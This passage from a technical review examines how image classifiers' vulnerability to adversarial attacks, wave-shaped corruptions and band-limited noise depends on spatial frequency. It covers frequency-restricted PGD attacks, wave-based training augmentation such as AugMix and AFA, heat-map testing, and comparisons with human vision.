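Another of their tests better shows which frequencies cause the damage. They combined the low frequencies of an adversarial image with the high frequencies of the original, or the reverse, so that the picture lost no detail. The middle and high frequencies of the perturbation did most of the harm to a standard ResNet-18, while the low and middle ones did most of the harm to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. This test identifies the frequencies that make an unrestricted attack effective, but an adversary might also succeed in bands that the unrestricted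 attack barely used.

### Forcing an attack into a band

To find out, researchers restrict the search itself. *Same Answer, Different Representations* gives a typical update rule:

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big(P_B\big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta_t))\big)\Big)$$

Each round of the attack:

1. computes the gradient of the loss at the current altered image and takes an ordinary PGD step of size α;
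2. transforms the whole perturbation, sets every coefficient outside the band to zero and transforms back, which is the operation P_B;
3. cuts back any pixel change larger than ε, which is the operation Π.

Like clipping in a heat-map test, the last step can put a little energy back outside the band.

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, instead filter the gradient and then take its signs. They use the discrete cosine transform, which is related to the Fourier transform but represents an image with cosines only. They acknowledge that taking the signs last makes their l-infinity perturbations leak into higher frequencies. Their l2 perturbations stay inside the band because they involve no sign step.

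An attack restricted to one frequency band cannot do more damage than the best unrestricted attack of the same size, because the unrestricted attack could use the same perturbation. If restricting a search makes it more successful, the original search must have missed a stronger perturbation. This affects how the early ImageNet results should be interpreted.

### Low-frequency attacks on ImageNet defences

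Researchers first confined attacks to low frequencies to reduce the number of queries needed. An attacker who sees only a model's answers has to search by trial and error, and using fewer frequencies leaves fewer perturbations to try. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) reports that the restriction cut the number of queries by a factor of two to four for several existing attacks. It also reports that low-frequency attacks defeated defences that transform the image before classifying it, even when the attacker knew neither the model nor the defence.

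Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, asked whether the smaller search space explains this success. They attacked adversarially trained ImageNet models and winning defences from a 2017 competition, with varying access to the models. Attacks improved significantly only when the restriction kept the low frequencies, so the smaller search space alone does not explain the success. Against low-frequency perturbations, the defended models were roughly as vulnerable as undefended ones.

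Restricting perturbations to low frequencies gave no advantage against cleanly trained models, whether Sharma and colleagues had full access to the model or transferred perturbations from another cleanly trained one. This suggests that the defences specifically failed to cover low frequencies. According to a blog post from RBC Borealis, the laboratory that published the study, standard searches almost always find high-frequency perturbations, so a defence built to stop those may not stop low-frequency ones.

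The result is strong evidence that these defences were less robust than reported, because the attacks used to test them had missed more damaging perturbations. It is weaker evidence about adversarial training in general, since the defences date from around 2017. The perturbations were also large, at up to 16/255 per pixel, which is twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Sharma and colleagues concede that people can see low-frequency patterns of that size, and take this as a reason to doubt that the l-infinity norm is a good measure of how much an image has changed.

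### The vulnerable band depends on the dataset

Maiya and colleagues argue that researchers came to associate adversarial examples with high frequencies largely because they experimented on CIFAR-10. Maiya's team attacked ResNet-18 networks at one frequency at a time, limiting perturbations to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks were more successful than low-frequency attacks against the naturally trained network, but less successful against the adversarially trained network. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training made attacks less successful across the spectrum but left the overall pattern the same.

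They also measured how strongly the network's highest class score responds to each frequency in the perturbation. In naturally trained networks, the response was strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but at low to middle frequencies on the two larger datasets. Adversarial training shifted the response to lower frequencies on CIFAR-10 and made it more concentrated for the other two datasets. The pattern was similar for a VGG-16, for l2 attacks and for ImageNet pictures shrunk to smaller sizes. The shrunken pictures are an important control because the number of pixels could otherwise have explained the difference between datasets.

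Leakage from the sign step is unlikely to explain these results. It would add some high frequencies to the low-frequency attacks, and since the natural CIFAR-10 network is vulnerable to high frequencies, this would make those attacks look more successful than they are. They were still less successful than the high-frequency ones.

Maiya and colleagues also hid 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies in the training images, then tested the network on ordinary images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Hiding most of the highest quarter made almost no difference except on CIFAR-10. These results measure which frequencies a network needs for learning, not how it responds to attack, but they may help explain why low-frequency attacks matter more on ImageNet.

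In the second, Maiya and colleagues shifted the weight of the perturbations used in adversarial training from high towards low frequencies. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, robustness rose and clean accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then dropped steeply, as one would expect if high frequencies matter more for attacks on that dataset. Robustness also dropped on ImageNet when low frequencies received 90% of the weight, which they attribute to neglecting the frequencies just above the middle of their scale.

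They number 64 frequencies in the zigzag order that JPEG uses and count the first half as low. In the standard order, that half includes vertical stripes that repeat about every 2.7 pixels, which the thirds scheme would count as high. "Low to middle" in their results therefore covers much more than the coarse patterns represented at the centre of a heat map.

Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on perturbations from a single band and found that the networks resisted attacks in that band, including at low frequencies. They say this contradicts Yin and colleagues' experiment with fog noise, but the network in that experiment also became more robust to low-frequency waves. It failed on real fog, which Maiya and colleagues did not test.

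### Are adversarial examples a high-frequency phenomenon?

The case for calling adversarial perturbations a high-frequency phenomenon rests on what standard attacks produce. Against naturally trained CIFAR-10 networks, their perturbations are strong at high frequencies relative to the image, and those frequencies cause much of the damage. Ortega Caro and colleagues' experiments with small filters offer a mechanism. Another argument, which Maiya and colleagues attribute to Wang and colleagues (2020), is that low-frequency perturbations visibly change the image and so don't qualify as adversarial. Maiya and colleagues reply that people can't see these perturbations on larger datasets. Sharma and colleagues did find the patterns visible, but at a limit four times the 4/255 that Maiya and colleagues used for ImageNet, so the two observations are compatible.

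The case against the high-frequency explanation is that attacks also succeed without high frequencies, and on ImageNet often do better at lower ones. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise. They split clean and adversarial images into bands using wavelets, which are short localised waves, and measured how similar the two images were within each band. Similarity was lowest in what they call the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands. An attack that combined these with the lowest band succeeded 99% of the time on average, more often than attacks on a single band.

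Their similarity measure is biased, however. It is the cosine of the angle between the clean and altered coefficients, so the same perturbation lowers it more in a band where the clean image's coefficients are small. Low similarity can therefore result from either a strong perturbation or a weak image signal in that band. The success of the combined attack is better evidence, and it mainly shows that an adversary gains from having several bands to choose from.

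"High-frequency" is a fair description of the perturbations that ordinary attacks find for naturally trained networks on CIFAR-10, provided that it means high relative to the photograph. The description is wrong for adversarial examples in general, and basing a defence on it is dangerous. Maiya and colleagues propose instead that the frequencies depend simply on the dataset, but this leaves out other factors. In their own results, the training method changes the vulnerable band on CIFAR-10, and later work indicates that the architecture matters too.

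### Transformers, diffusion features and vision-language models

Chen and colleagues repeated their filtering test on three vision transformers. When the filter left only low frequencies, convolutional networks were about equally accurate on adversarial and clean images. The transformers were 10 to 20 points less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones, and the gap widened quickly as the filter let in middle frequencies. The same difference between architectures appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and with four kinds of attack. A low-pass filter would therefore protect a transformer even less than a convolutional network.

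A low-frequency perturbation spectrum does not show that a network is robust. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes a linear classifier trained on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from images. The researchers attacked the combination with 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10. The resulting perturbations had relatively little high-frequency energy, much like those for an adversarially trained network. The classifier resisted small perturbations better than a standard network did, but was far less robust to larger ones than an adversarially trained network. The researchers scaled each spectrum to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison shows only the frequencies at which the perturbations are strongest.

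They then used the diffusion features to guide adversarial training, rewarding the network for producing similar features. Accuracy under a strong set of attacks rose from 63.4% to 64.1%, and the network's gradients shrank most at low frequencies, where they had been largest. Using a classifier trained on noisy images as the guide instead increased sensitivity to middle and high frequencies, and accuracy under attack fell to 62.6%. These changes are small but consistent with the idea that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has the most room to improve at low frequencies.

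*Same Answer, Different Representations* also reports that PGD attacks confined to low or high frequencies succeeded about as often as unrestricted attacks against a model that answers questions about images. The attacks had a limit of 8/255 and were tested with 400 questions on Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model as in the paper's noise test. They succeeded in 81% of cases without a frequency restriction, 79% with low frequencies only and 82% with high frequencies only. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the differences are too small to rank the bands.

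PGD changed about 95% of the answers, compared with about half for random noise. The noise figure is oddly high, given that rotating the picture changed only 12% of the same model's answers and covering part of it with misleading text changed 19%. Something in the test other than the noise may have caused many of the changes. The PGD result is easier to accept, but it comes from a single small model, and success rates were so high in every band that a difference between bands could easily go unnoticed. Repeating the attack at 1/255 or 2/255 would better show whether one band is weaker than another.

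## Training classifiers on the test waves

An obvious remedy for the many errors that single waves cause is to add the waves to the training images. Two groups tried this, in 2022 and 2024, and both made networks much more tolerant of waves. But a network trained on the test patterns may do well on the heat map without being much more robust to anything else.

### Adding waves to AugMix

Soklaski and colleagues started from AugMix, an augmentation method that Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *AugMix*. For each training image, AugMix:

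1. makes three copies and applies one to three random operations to each, such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of brightness levels;
2. blends the three copies using random weights;
3. blends the result with the original image, again using a random weight.

It does this twice per image and penalises the network if its class probabilities for the original (p₀) and the two altered versions (p₁ and p₂) disagree. The penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

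$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\big),\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{3}(p_0+p_1+p_2)$$

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the penalty is zero only when all three distributions are identical. On CIFAR-10-C, random operations alone cut a Wide ResNet's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Blending lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 11.2%.

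Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix every operation that resembled a test corruption, including noise, blur and changes in contrast or brightness. They cite earlier findings that networks trained on particular corruptions tend to memorise them and do poorly on new ones. In their CIFAR-10 heat map, the AugMix network stayed robust at low frequencies and made far fewer errors than the naturally trained network at middle and high frequencies.

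Soklaski and colleagues added a single wave as a tenth operation. They drew its norm from between 1 and 2 per channel and set its phase to zero, one third or two thirds of a cycle. They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with four random seeds per method, and tested them on waves with a phase not used in training and norms of up to 4. The table gives percentage error rates on CIFAR-10 with waves of norm 4.

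| Training | Clean | Average over all waves | Worst wave | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 5.7 | 68 | 90 | 27.0 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 53 | 90 | 10.9 |
| AugMix with waves | 5.2 | 19 | 44 | 9.9 |

On CIFAR-100, training on images with added waves cut the average error at norm 4 from 78% to 43%, and the error on CIFAR-100-C from 36.3% to 34.8%. The error on clean images rose slightly, from 24.2% to 24.9%.

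The new phase is a weak test. According to the appendix, it is three quarters of a cycle, a twelfth of a cycle from the nearest training phase, so the test wave has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with a wave used in training. Some training images also contained waves at other positions, because AugMix can shift or rotate a copy of the image after adding the wave.

The larger norms are a much better test, particularly because AugMix weakens its waves. On average, a copy contributes a sixth of the final image, so a typical training wave has a norm of about 0.25, a sixteenth of the largest test norm. By a rough calculation, slightly fewer than half of the altered images contain a wave. The network therefore learned to tolerate strong waves by training on faint and fairly infrequent ones.

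The gain on CIFAR-10-C probably did not come just from having more kinds of operation. As a control, Soklaski and colleagues instead gave AugMix extra colour, brightness and sharpness operations, some of which overlap with the test corruptions. The CIFAR-10-C error stayed at 10.9%, although the CIFAR-100-C error fell by 0.8 points.

At the highest severity, training on the waves improved accuracy by more than ten percentage points on several noise and digital corruptions, but the network did worse on contrast and impulse noise than with AugMix alone. The impulse noise result is surprising because scattered bright and dark pixels have energy at every frequency, and the network had become more tolerant of waves at every frequency. However, impulse noise changes a few pixels drastically, while a wave changes nearly all of them moderately.

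### Grey stripes and coloured stripes

Soklaski and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of drawing heat maps. Yin and colleagues gave each colour channel its own random sign, as did Hendrycks and colleagues. The AugMix network looked fairly robust in a map drawn this way, but when Soklaski and colleagues used the same sign in all three channels, some high-frequency waves with a norm of only 2 raised its CIFAR-10 error to about 80%.

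The usual map can miss this because only about a quarter of the images in each cell get grey stripes. The rest get coloured ones, divided about equally by which channel, red, green or blue, has the odd sign:

$$E_{\text{cell}}=\tfrac{1}{4}\left(E_{\text{grey}}+E_{\text{red}}+E_{\text{green}}+E_{\text{blue}}\right)$$

Suppose grey stripes at some frequency raise the error rate to 80%, while coloured stripes leave it at 5%, about the clean rate. The cell then shows 24%, which looks like moderate robustness.

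Grey stripes tended to do more damage at high frequencies, while stripes with random channel signs tended to do more at middle and low frequencies. Soklaski and colleagues don't explain the pattern. It may arise because fine detail in photographs consists mostly of changes in brightness, so the filters that detect it add up the three channels. A filter that weights the channels equally responds only a third as strongly when one channel has the opposite sign. At low frequencies, coloured stripes tint large parts of the picture, which may cause more errors than a change in shading.

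The published maps' finding that naturally trained CIFAR-10 networks are fragile at high frequencies is safe, since grey stripes would probably make it stronger. Claims that a network is robust at high frequencies are less secure, including those for Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training. Krishnamachari and colleagues measured gradients that correspond to grey stripes and found that adversarial training still shifted them towards low frequencies, which gives the claim for adversarial training some support. Gaussian augmentation barely shifted them, so its map most needs a repeat with matching signs.

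Testing only grey stripes, as Tsuzuku and Sato did, has the opposite weakness, particularly at low frequencies. A tester can avoid both problems by drawing two maps, which takes little extra computation for CIFAR-10. Even when the norms match, maps from different papers are comparable only if the testers handled the signs the same way.

### Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation

Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis Functions to Bridge Augmentation Gap*, extended wave training to full-size ImageNet pictures. Their method, Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation (AFA), adds a different wave to each colour channel c:

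$$x_c^a=\mathrm{Clamp}_{[0,1]}\big(x_c+\sigma_c A_{f_c,\omega_c}\big)$$

A is a wave of norm 1 with a random frequency f and direction ω, and Clamp limits pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. The strength σ comes from an exponential distribution, so most waves are weak but a few are very strong. A mean strength of 10 to 15 gave the largest gains in robustness.

Images with such strong stripes disrupt batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's output using the mean and variance of the current batch. AFA therefore keeps two sets of normalisation settings, a main one for ordinary training images and an auxiliary one for striped images. Both kinds of image pass through the same filters, and the training loss is the average of their two losses. Convolutional networks use only the main settings during testing.

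Using separate, auxiliary settings for the striped images improved accuracy on both corrupted and clean images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained without striped images averaged 73.7% accuracy on corrupted images. Training with striped images raised this to 83.3% when they went through the main settings and 88.2% when they went through the auxiliary ones. Accuracy on clean images was 94.2% without striped images, 92.4% with them in the main settings and 94.7% with them in the auxiliary settings.

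For ImageNet, the table gives accuracy in per cent without and with AFA. ImageNet-C-bar is Mintun and colleagues' benchmark of ten further corruptions. ImageNet-3DCC has corruptions that depend on a scene's depth, ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-v2 is a newly collected test set. The transformer is a compact design that begins with convolutions.

| Test images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
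|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.9 / 68.2 | 75.6 / 76.5 | 76.4 / 76.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 32.9 / 35.9 | 39.2 / 46.2 | 43.9 / 51.9 |
| ImageNet-C-bar | 34.8 / 41.7 | 39.9 / 47.6 | 50.3 / 58.5 |
| ImageNet-3DCC | 34.9 / 37.1 | 41.2 / 46.2 | 43.4 / 50.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.1 / 32.8 | 36.2 / 38.1 | 35.6 / 39.0 |
| ImageNet-v2 | 64.3 / 63.7 | 70.8 / 72.0 | 71.2 / 71.9 |

AFA draws its waves at random rather than searching for damaging ones, although Vaish and colleagues call the striped images adversarial. They compared AFA with AugMax, which searches for the most harmful mixture of image operations. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-18 trained with AugMix and AugMax was 36.5% accurate, compared with 41.1% for AugMix and AFA. Most of that gap came from the loss function, since AFA scored only 36.8% when both methods used the Jensen-Shannon penalty. The stronger argument for AFA is that it only doubles the computation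 of standard training, while AugMax multiplies it by eight.

Vaish and colleagues also drew ImageNet heat maps for the ResNet-18. Networks trained with standard augmentation, or with either of two recent mixtures of image operations, were vulnerable at low and at middle-to-high frequencies. Adding AFA to the two mixtures reduced errors, especially at middle-to-high frequencies. They describe each wave's strength as varying at random up to the nominal norm, so these maps probably used weaker waves than a standard map with the same setting.

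### Heat maps of networks that never trained on waves

Researchers also use heat maps to judge training changes that don't involve the waves, which makes the map a more independent test. In *Does Data Augmentation Benefit from Split BatchNorms?*, Merchant, Zoph and Cubuk (2020) trained a small Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with two sets of normalisation settings. They used the main set for images with only flips, crops and a blanked-out square, and the auxiliary set for heavily altered images.

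With its main settings, the network was 96.3% accurate on clean images, compared with 95.8% for a network trained only on heavily altered images. But its error on CIFAR-10-C was higher, at 19.1% against 15.9%. Merchant and colleagues drew heat maps at a norm of 8, twice the usual size. The network was highly sensitive with the main settings, particularly to high frequencies, and more robust with the auxiliary settings. Averaging the predictions from the two settings preserved most of that robustness.

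The filters were identical in all three maps, so normalisation alone can substantially change a network's response to waves. This is a reason not to infer robustness directly from the frequencies that individual filters pass. AFA discards the auxiliary settings of its convolutional networks before testing. An experiment could test the networks with those settings instead, since they might make the networks even more robust.

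*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, from September 2026, uses the map to measure the damage from pruning, which removes most of a network's weights to make it faster. For each wave (i,j), it computes a degradation rate:

$$D_{i,j}=100\left(\frac{P_{i,j}}{Q_{i,j}}-1\right)$$

P is the pruned network's error rate under that wave, and Q is the error rate of the dense (unpruned) network. The table compares four pruning methods that each removed 90% of the weights of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last row is the paper's own method. The first three columns of figures are average degradation rates and the last two are accuracies, all in per cent.

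| Network | Low frequencies | High frequencies | All waves | CIFAR-10-C | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | – | – | 78.2 | 96.1 |
| OBD | 9.45 | 3.80 | 5.02 | 75.5 | 93.6 |
| HAP | 10.45 | 3.52 | 5.01 | 75.9 | 95.8 |
| AdaSAP | 12.46 | 15.29 | 14.68 | 67.7 | 89.6 |
| SA-SAM | 1.94 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 77.7 | 96.1 |

The average over all waves ranks the four methods in the same order as accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. It also provides information that clean accuracy does not. HAP beats OBD by about two points on clean images, but the two are almost level on both waves and corruptions. Four networks are a small sample, but this is a good result for the heat map.

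The separate columns for low and high frequencies are easier to misread, because the formula divides by the dense network's error. An increase in error from 10% to 12% counts as a 20% degradation, while an increase from 80% to 82% counts as 2.5%. Dense networks usually make fewer errors at low frequencies, so equal losses in accuracy produce larger degradation rates there. This may partly explain the low-frequency weakness of OBD and HAP. Reporting the plain difference in error rates as well would show whether it does.

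### What a map measures after training on its waves

Heat maps agreed with the error on corrupted images in the pruning study, but the two diverge sharply in the results of Soklaski and colleagues. Going from flips and crops to AugMix reduced the average error under waves by only 22%, but the error on CIFAR-10-C by 60%. Adding waves to AugMix then reduced the error under waves by 64% and the error on CIFAR-10-C by 9%. Judged by the heat map alone, the second change would have seemed far more valuable than the first.

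Waves were also a poor substitute for AugMix's other operations. With waves as the only operation, the CIFAR-10-C error was 18.1%, lower than the 27.0% for flips and crops but higher than the 10.9% for ordinary AugMix.

An experiment by Mintun and colleagues helps to explain why a test loses value so easily. They trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and varied the proportions. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. A network needs only a few examples of a disturbance to learn to handle it, which is consistent with Soklaski and colleagues' training, where the waves were faint and infrequent. A test can also lose value when the training leaves out the exact test corruption but includes something similar. In another experiment by Mintun and colleagues, networks trained on overlaid, shifted copies of an image became better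 at handling motion blur, which the overlay resembles.

The corruption benchmark ImageNet-C-bar was a fully independent test of earlier methods, but it is also not one for AFA, because two of its ten corruptions, single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves, closely resemble AFA's training waves. For the ResNet-18, AFA gained 6.9 points on ImageNet-C-bar and only 3.0 on ImageNet-C. Vaish and colleagues report that gains were generally clearest on noise, including both sine-wave corruptions.

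Training on waves can also improve a network's accuracy on other kinds of test images. AFA raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 5 points on ImageNet-3DCC and by about 2 on ImageNet-R, whose pictures contain no added stripes. Some transfer to noise is expected, because noise is a sum of many waves. But the gains shrink as the test images become less like the training waves, and for the ResNet-18 they disappear on ImageNet-R. The fog-noise experiment had already shown that a network can become more tolerant of low-frequency waves while its accuracy on real fog falls.

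For a network trained on waves, a good heat map is mainly evidence that the training worked. It can still reveal remaining weaknesses, such as the wave that caused a 44% error rate at norm 4, but it no longer allows a fair comparison with other networks. Soklaski and colleagues ask how reliable the Fourier perspective on robustness is, and propose testing whether wave training also protects against universal perturbations found by optimisation. That would be a harder test, because an optimiser can combine many waves and search for any weakness that remains after training.

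## People and networks under noise in narrow frequency bands

Heat maps compare networks with one another, but a similar test can compare networks with people. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise from one frequency band at a time to photographs. They tested how 14 people and 76 networks classified the object in each picture, using the same pictures and the same 16 categories for both.

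### Critical band masking

Critical band masking is a method from hearing research. It assumes that noise disrupts recognition most at the frequencies an observer uses and has little effect at others. Solomon and Pelli adapted the method in 1994 to find which frequencies people use to identify letters.

Subramanian and colleagues:

1. took 1,100 ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories, such as bear, car and clock;
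2. turned them grey and cut their contrast to 20%, so that strong noise would rarely push a pixel past black or white;
3. filtered Gaussian noise into one of seven bands, centred at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image, each an octave wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency);
4. added the noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, or left it out;
5. recorded the share of correct answers for each band and noise level.

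The threshold for a band is the noise level that brings accuracy down to 50%, where random guessing would give about 6%. Each threshold becomes a sensitivity score: 4 for a threshold of 0.02, 3 for 0.04, 2 for 0.08 and 1 for 0.16. If accuracy stays above 50% even with the strongest noise, the score is 0. Subramanian and colleagues then fit a bell curve to the seven scores:

$$f(x)=A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

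Here x is the number of the band, from 0 for the coarsest to 6 for the finest, so each step is one octave. The curve gives three properties:

- The centre frequency, 1.75 × 2^μ cycles per image, is where noise does the most harm.
- The bandwidth, 2σ√(ln 4) or about 2.35σ octaves, is the width of the curve at half its height.
- The peak noise sensitivity, 2^(A−4), equals 1 if the peak corresponds to a threshold of 0.02 and ½ if it corresponds to 0.04.

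### The band that people use

The average curve for the 14 people was centred at 39.6 cycles per image and was 1.00 octave wide. Earlier experiments had found widths of one to two octaves for detecting stripes and about 1.6 for reading letters. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that people use the same narrow band for all three tasks. This surprised the researchers because photographs contain useful features of many sizes.

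The band is clearly narrow, but the test can't show that it is exactly one octave wide. The fitted curve has a height of 2 at 28 and 56 cycles and is almost zero in the other five bands. Most likely, only those two bands had a measurable threshold, and the fit placed an untested peak of 4 between them. A curve with a peak of 3 through the same two points would be 1.3 octaves wide. Fitting each person separately gave an average width of 1.43 octaves.

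Another kind of evidence points to lower frequencies. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* measures how often a CLIP model and people make mistakes on the same pictures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Blurring the model's pictures raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.37. The best blur had a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels, which in a 224-pixel picture removes about 98% of the amplitude at 40 cycles, the middle of the band that Subramanian and colleagues found.

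Viewing time may explain part of the conflict. People in the blurring study saw each picture for a fifth of a second, and brief viewing shifts the eye's sensitivity towards low frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked. The two studies also measure different things, since a blur can make a model's mistakes more like people's without preserving the frequencies that people use.

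### Wider bands in networks

All 76 networks had wider bands than people. Subramanian and colleagues describe the networks' bands as two to four times as wide, with a range of 2.30 to 5.98 octaves. Most were between 3 and 5.5 octaves wide, according to the paper's fitted parameters.

A standard ResNet-50 was most sensitive to noise at a centre frequency of 39 cycles, almost the same as for people, but its sensitivity curve was 4.0 octaves wide. The curve stays above half its peak height from about 10 cycles to the finest detail in the picture, so the network also makes errors under coarser and finer noise that people tolerate.

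The measurements are too coarse to show small differences between networks. Each condition had only about 31 pictures, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points. The thresholds take only five values, so many networks, including ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, have identical fits.

Accuracy without noise can also affect the width. An observer who starts at 85% must lose 35 points to reach the 50% threshold, while one who starts at 55% must lose only 5, so even slightly harmful noise gives the second observer a threshold in almost every band. This could explain part of the difference between people and the weaker networks, but it is unlikely to explain why every network had a wider band.

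### Band noise compared with single waves

Each point on a heat map gives the error rate under one wave of fixed norm, while critical band masking measures a threshold, the most random noise an observer can tolerate. Strong waves can push much of a heat map close to random guessing, and measuring a threshold avoids this. But critical band masking requires more than 50% accuracy without noise, while a heat map can also test less accurate networks.

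The noise covers every orientation and crest position in its band, so the result depends less on the choice of a particular wave. But the same noise energy is spread over about 60 independent patterns in the octave around 3.5 cycles and roughly 15,000 in the octave around 56 cycles. A network could therefore tolerate the noise in the finer octave and still fail under one strong wave from it.

Bands one octave wide make it easier to compare low and high frequencies. A single wave of fixed norm is much stronger relative to a photograph's content at high frequencies than at low ones. Under the 1/f rule, however, a photograph has about equal energy in every octave, because higher octaves contain more waves, which offsets the waves' lower amplitude. So noise with equal energy per octave is about equally strong relative to the photograph in every band.

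The two tests also differ in frequency range and noise strength. Yin and colleagues' main ImageNet maps stop at 31 cycles in each direction, so they leave out most of the band that people use. Their waves were weaker relative to the picture, with a root-mean-square change of 0.07 at full contrast. The masking test cuts contrast to a fifth, so its weakest noise, at 0.02, is equivalent to a change of 0.10 at full contrast.

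### Does a wider band fit a shift to low frequencies?

Subramanian and colleagues found that adversarial training made the band of a ResNet-50 even wider. This seems to conflict with the claim that adversarial training shifts networks towards low frequencies, since a simple shift would lower the centre frequency without changing the width.

Gavrikov and Keuper repeated the test with all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures in every condition and 1,000 possible answers. They also divided each accuracy by the network's accuracy on low-contrast pictures without noise, which matters because adversarial training lowers accuracy at low contrast. According to the supplement, three of the most strongly trained networks were below 50% accurate before Subramanian and colleagues added any noise, although the main text gives a width for one of them.

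The table compares ResNet-50s trained with different l2 limits. Widths are in octaves and centres in cycles per image. The last row gives Gavrikov and Keuper's measure of low-frequency bias, which is based on low-pass-filtered images.

| l2 limit in training | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width, Subramanian and colleagues | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6.4 | – | – |
| Centre, Subramanian and colleagues | 33 | 28 | 34 | 30 | – | – |
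| Width, Gavrikov and Keuper | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Centre, Gavrikov and Keuper | 55 | 42 | 41 | 58 | 58 | 46 |
| Low-frequency bias | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

In both studies, the bands widened, though not at every step, and the centre frequency did not fall steadily. Low-frequency bias, however, rose at every step in the table. A network can therefore have a wider band and also rely more on low frequencies.

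The shape of the fitted curve helps to explain this. In Subramanian and colleagues' data, the curve for a limit of 0 is still above half height at 112 cycles, the highest frequency they tested, so it has little room to widen at that end. Each additional point in the fitted sensitivity score means that half as much noise is enough to reach the threshold. Between limits of 0 and 0.25, the score rises from 1.0 to 2.1 at 3.5 cycles, but only from 2.9 to 3.2 at 112 cycles. Most of the added sensitivity is therefore at low frequencies, even though the peak barely moves.

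This agrees with the low-frequency weakness in Yin and colleagues' maps, but it doesn't reproduce the large gain in high-frequency tolerance that they found on CIFAR-10. The larger pictures or the low contrast may explain the difference. Low contrast makes adversarially trained networks less accurate under any kind of noise. Gavrikov and Keuper's correction reduces this effect, and the widening remained after it was applied.

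### Correlations with shape bias and robustness

Subramanian and colleagues also asked whether the band's properties predict how a network behaves in other tests, including one of shape bias. That test used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A network with a high shape bias usually answers "cat", as people do. Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks, and all three properties together explained 51%.

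The results for robustness were less consistent. Among the adversarially trained networks, the three properties explained 66% of the variation in accuracy under PGD. Wider bands went with greater robustness in these networks, but with lower robustness in the others. The attack had an unusually large l-infinity limit of 0.1 (about 26/255). When Subramanian and colleagues reduced it to 4/255, the correlation with bandwidth among the adversarially trained networks disappeared. They suggest that even mild adversarial training was enough to resist the weaker attack, so it no longer separated these networks.

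The 66% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If the supplement's list of exclusions is right, only seven of these networks remained, including the one with a limit of zero. With seven networks, three unrelated measurements would on average explain half the variation by chance. Subramanian and colleagues also report significant correlations for bandwidth and peak sensitivity separately, but the networks differ only in the strength of their adversarial training, so anything that changes with that strength will correlate with robustness.

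Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrowing a network's band towards the human one might make it more robust. Adversarial training is evidence against a simple version of this idea, because it raised robustness while widening the band. Gavrikov and Keuper similarly found that, across 48 networks, those with wider bands tended to resist attacks better, though they were less accurate on clean and corrupted pictures. Centre frequency did not correlate with any of their benchmarks.

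### Networks guided by brain recordings

Testing whether frequency preference causes robustness requires changing the preference and seeing whether robustness changes too. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) began such a test in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* by training ResNet-18 networks to classify pictures and match human brain activity at the same time. The brain recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity through changes in blood flow. The recordings covered only some of the pictures, so the researchers first trained separate models to predict the brain's response to the rest.

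Seven networks each received guidance from a different area of the brain's visual system. Robustness to PGD was lowest with guidance from the early areas, V1 and V2, and highest with guidance from TO, a late area involved in recognising objects. Networks guided by random signals, or by brain responses to the wrong pictures, were about as vulnerable as an unguided network. The gain in robustness therefore depended on information about how the brain responds to each picture.

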